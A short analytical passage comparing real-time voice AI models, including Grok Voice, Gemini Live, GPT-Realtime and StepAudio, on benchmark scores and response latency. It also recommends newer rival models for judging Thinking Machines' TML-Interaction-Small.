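In June, Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 had the best τ-Voice score, at 52.1%. The best score is now 82.8%. Google has also fixed much of Gemini's poor timing. Gemini 3.8 Live scores 96.1% on Conversational Dynamics, almost 24 points more than Gemini 3.1 at minimal thinking.

At minimal thinking, GPT-Realtime-2.1 is faster than GPT-Realtime-2 and scores much higher on Big Bench Audio, but 3.4 points lower on Conversational Dynamics.

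The best commercial models now score almost the same on Conversational Dynamics, and responding faster doesn't raise the score. StepAudio 3 Realtime leads with 98.9%, although it takes 8.83 seconds to produce its first audio on the reasoning questions, which is longer than most people would tolerate in a conversation.

Some new products have no published results. Meta announced in November that it was rolling out real-time voice in its Muse app in the US (*Give Your Muse a Voice*, 2026). Meta says users can interrupt the assistant and that its avatar reacts while they talk, but gives no test scores.

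The May rivals are still the right ones for checking what Thinking Machines claimed in May, but judging how good TML-Interaction-Small is now requires newer ones. GPT-Live-1 would be a better choice because, like TML-Interaction-Small, it listens while it speaks and passes hard questions to a second model, and developers can already use it. Grok Voice 3.0 would be a good second choice, since it combines high scores for timing, task success and preference with a short wait. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live still belongs in the comparison because, with thinking set to minimal, it remained the model that people in the arena most liked talking to.
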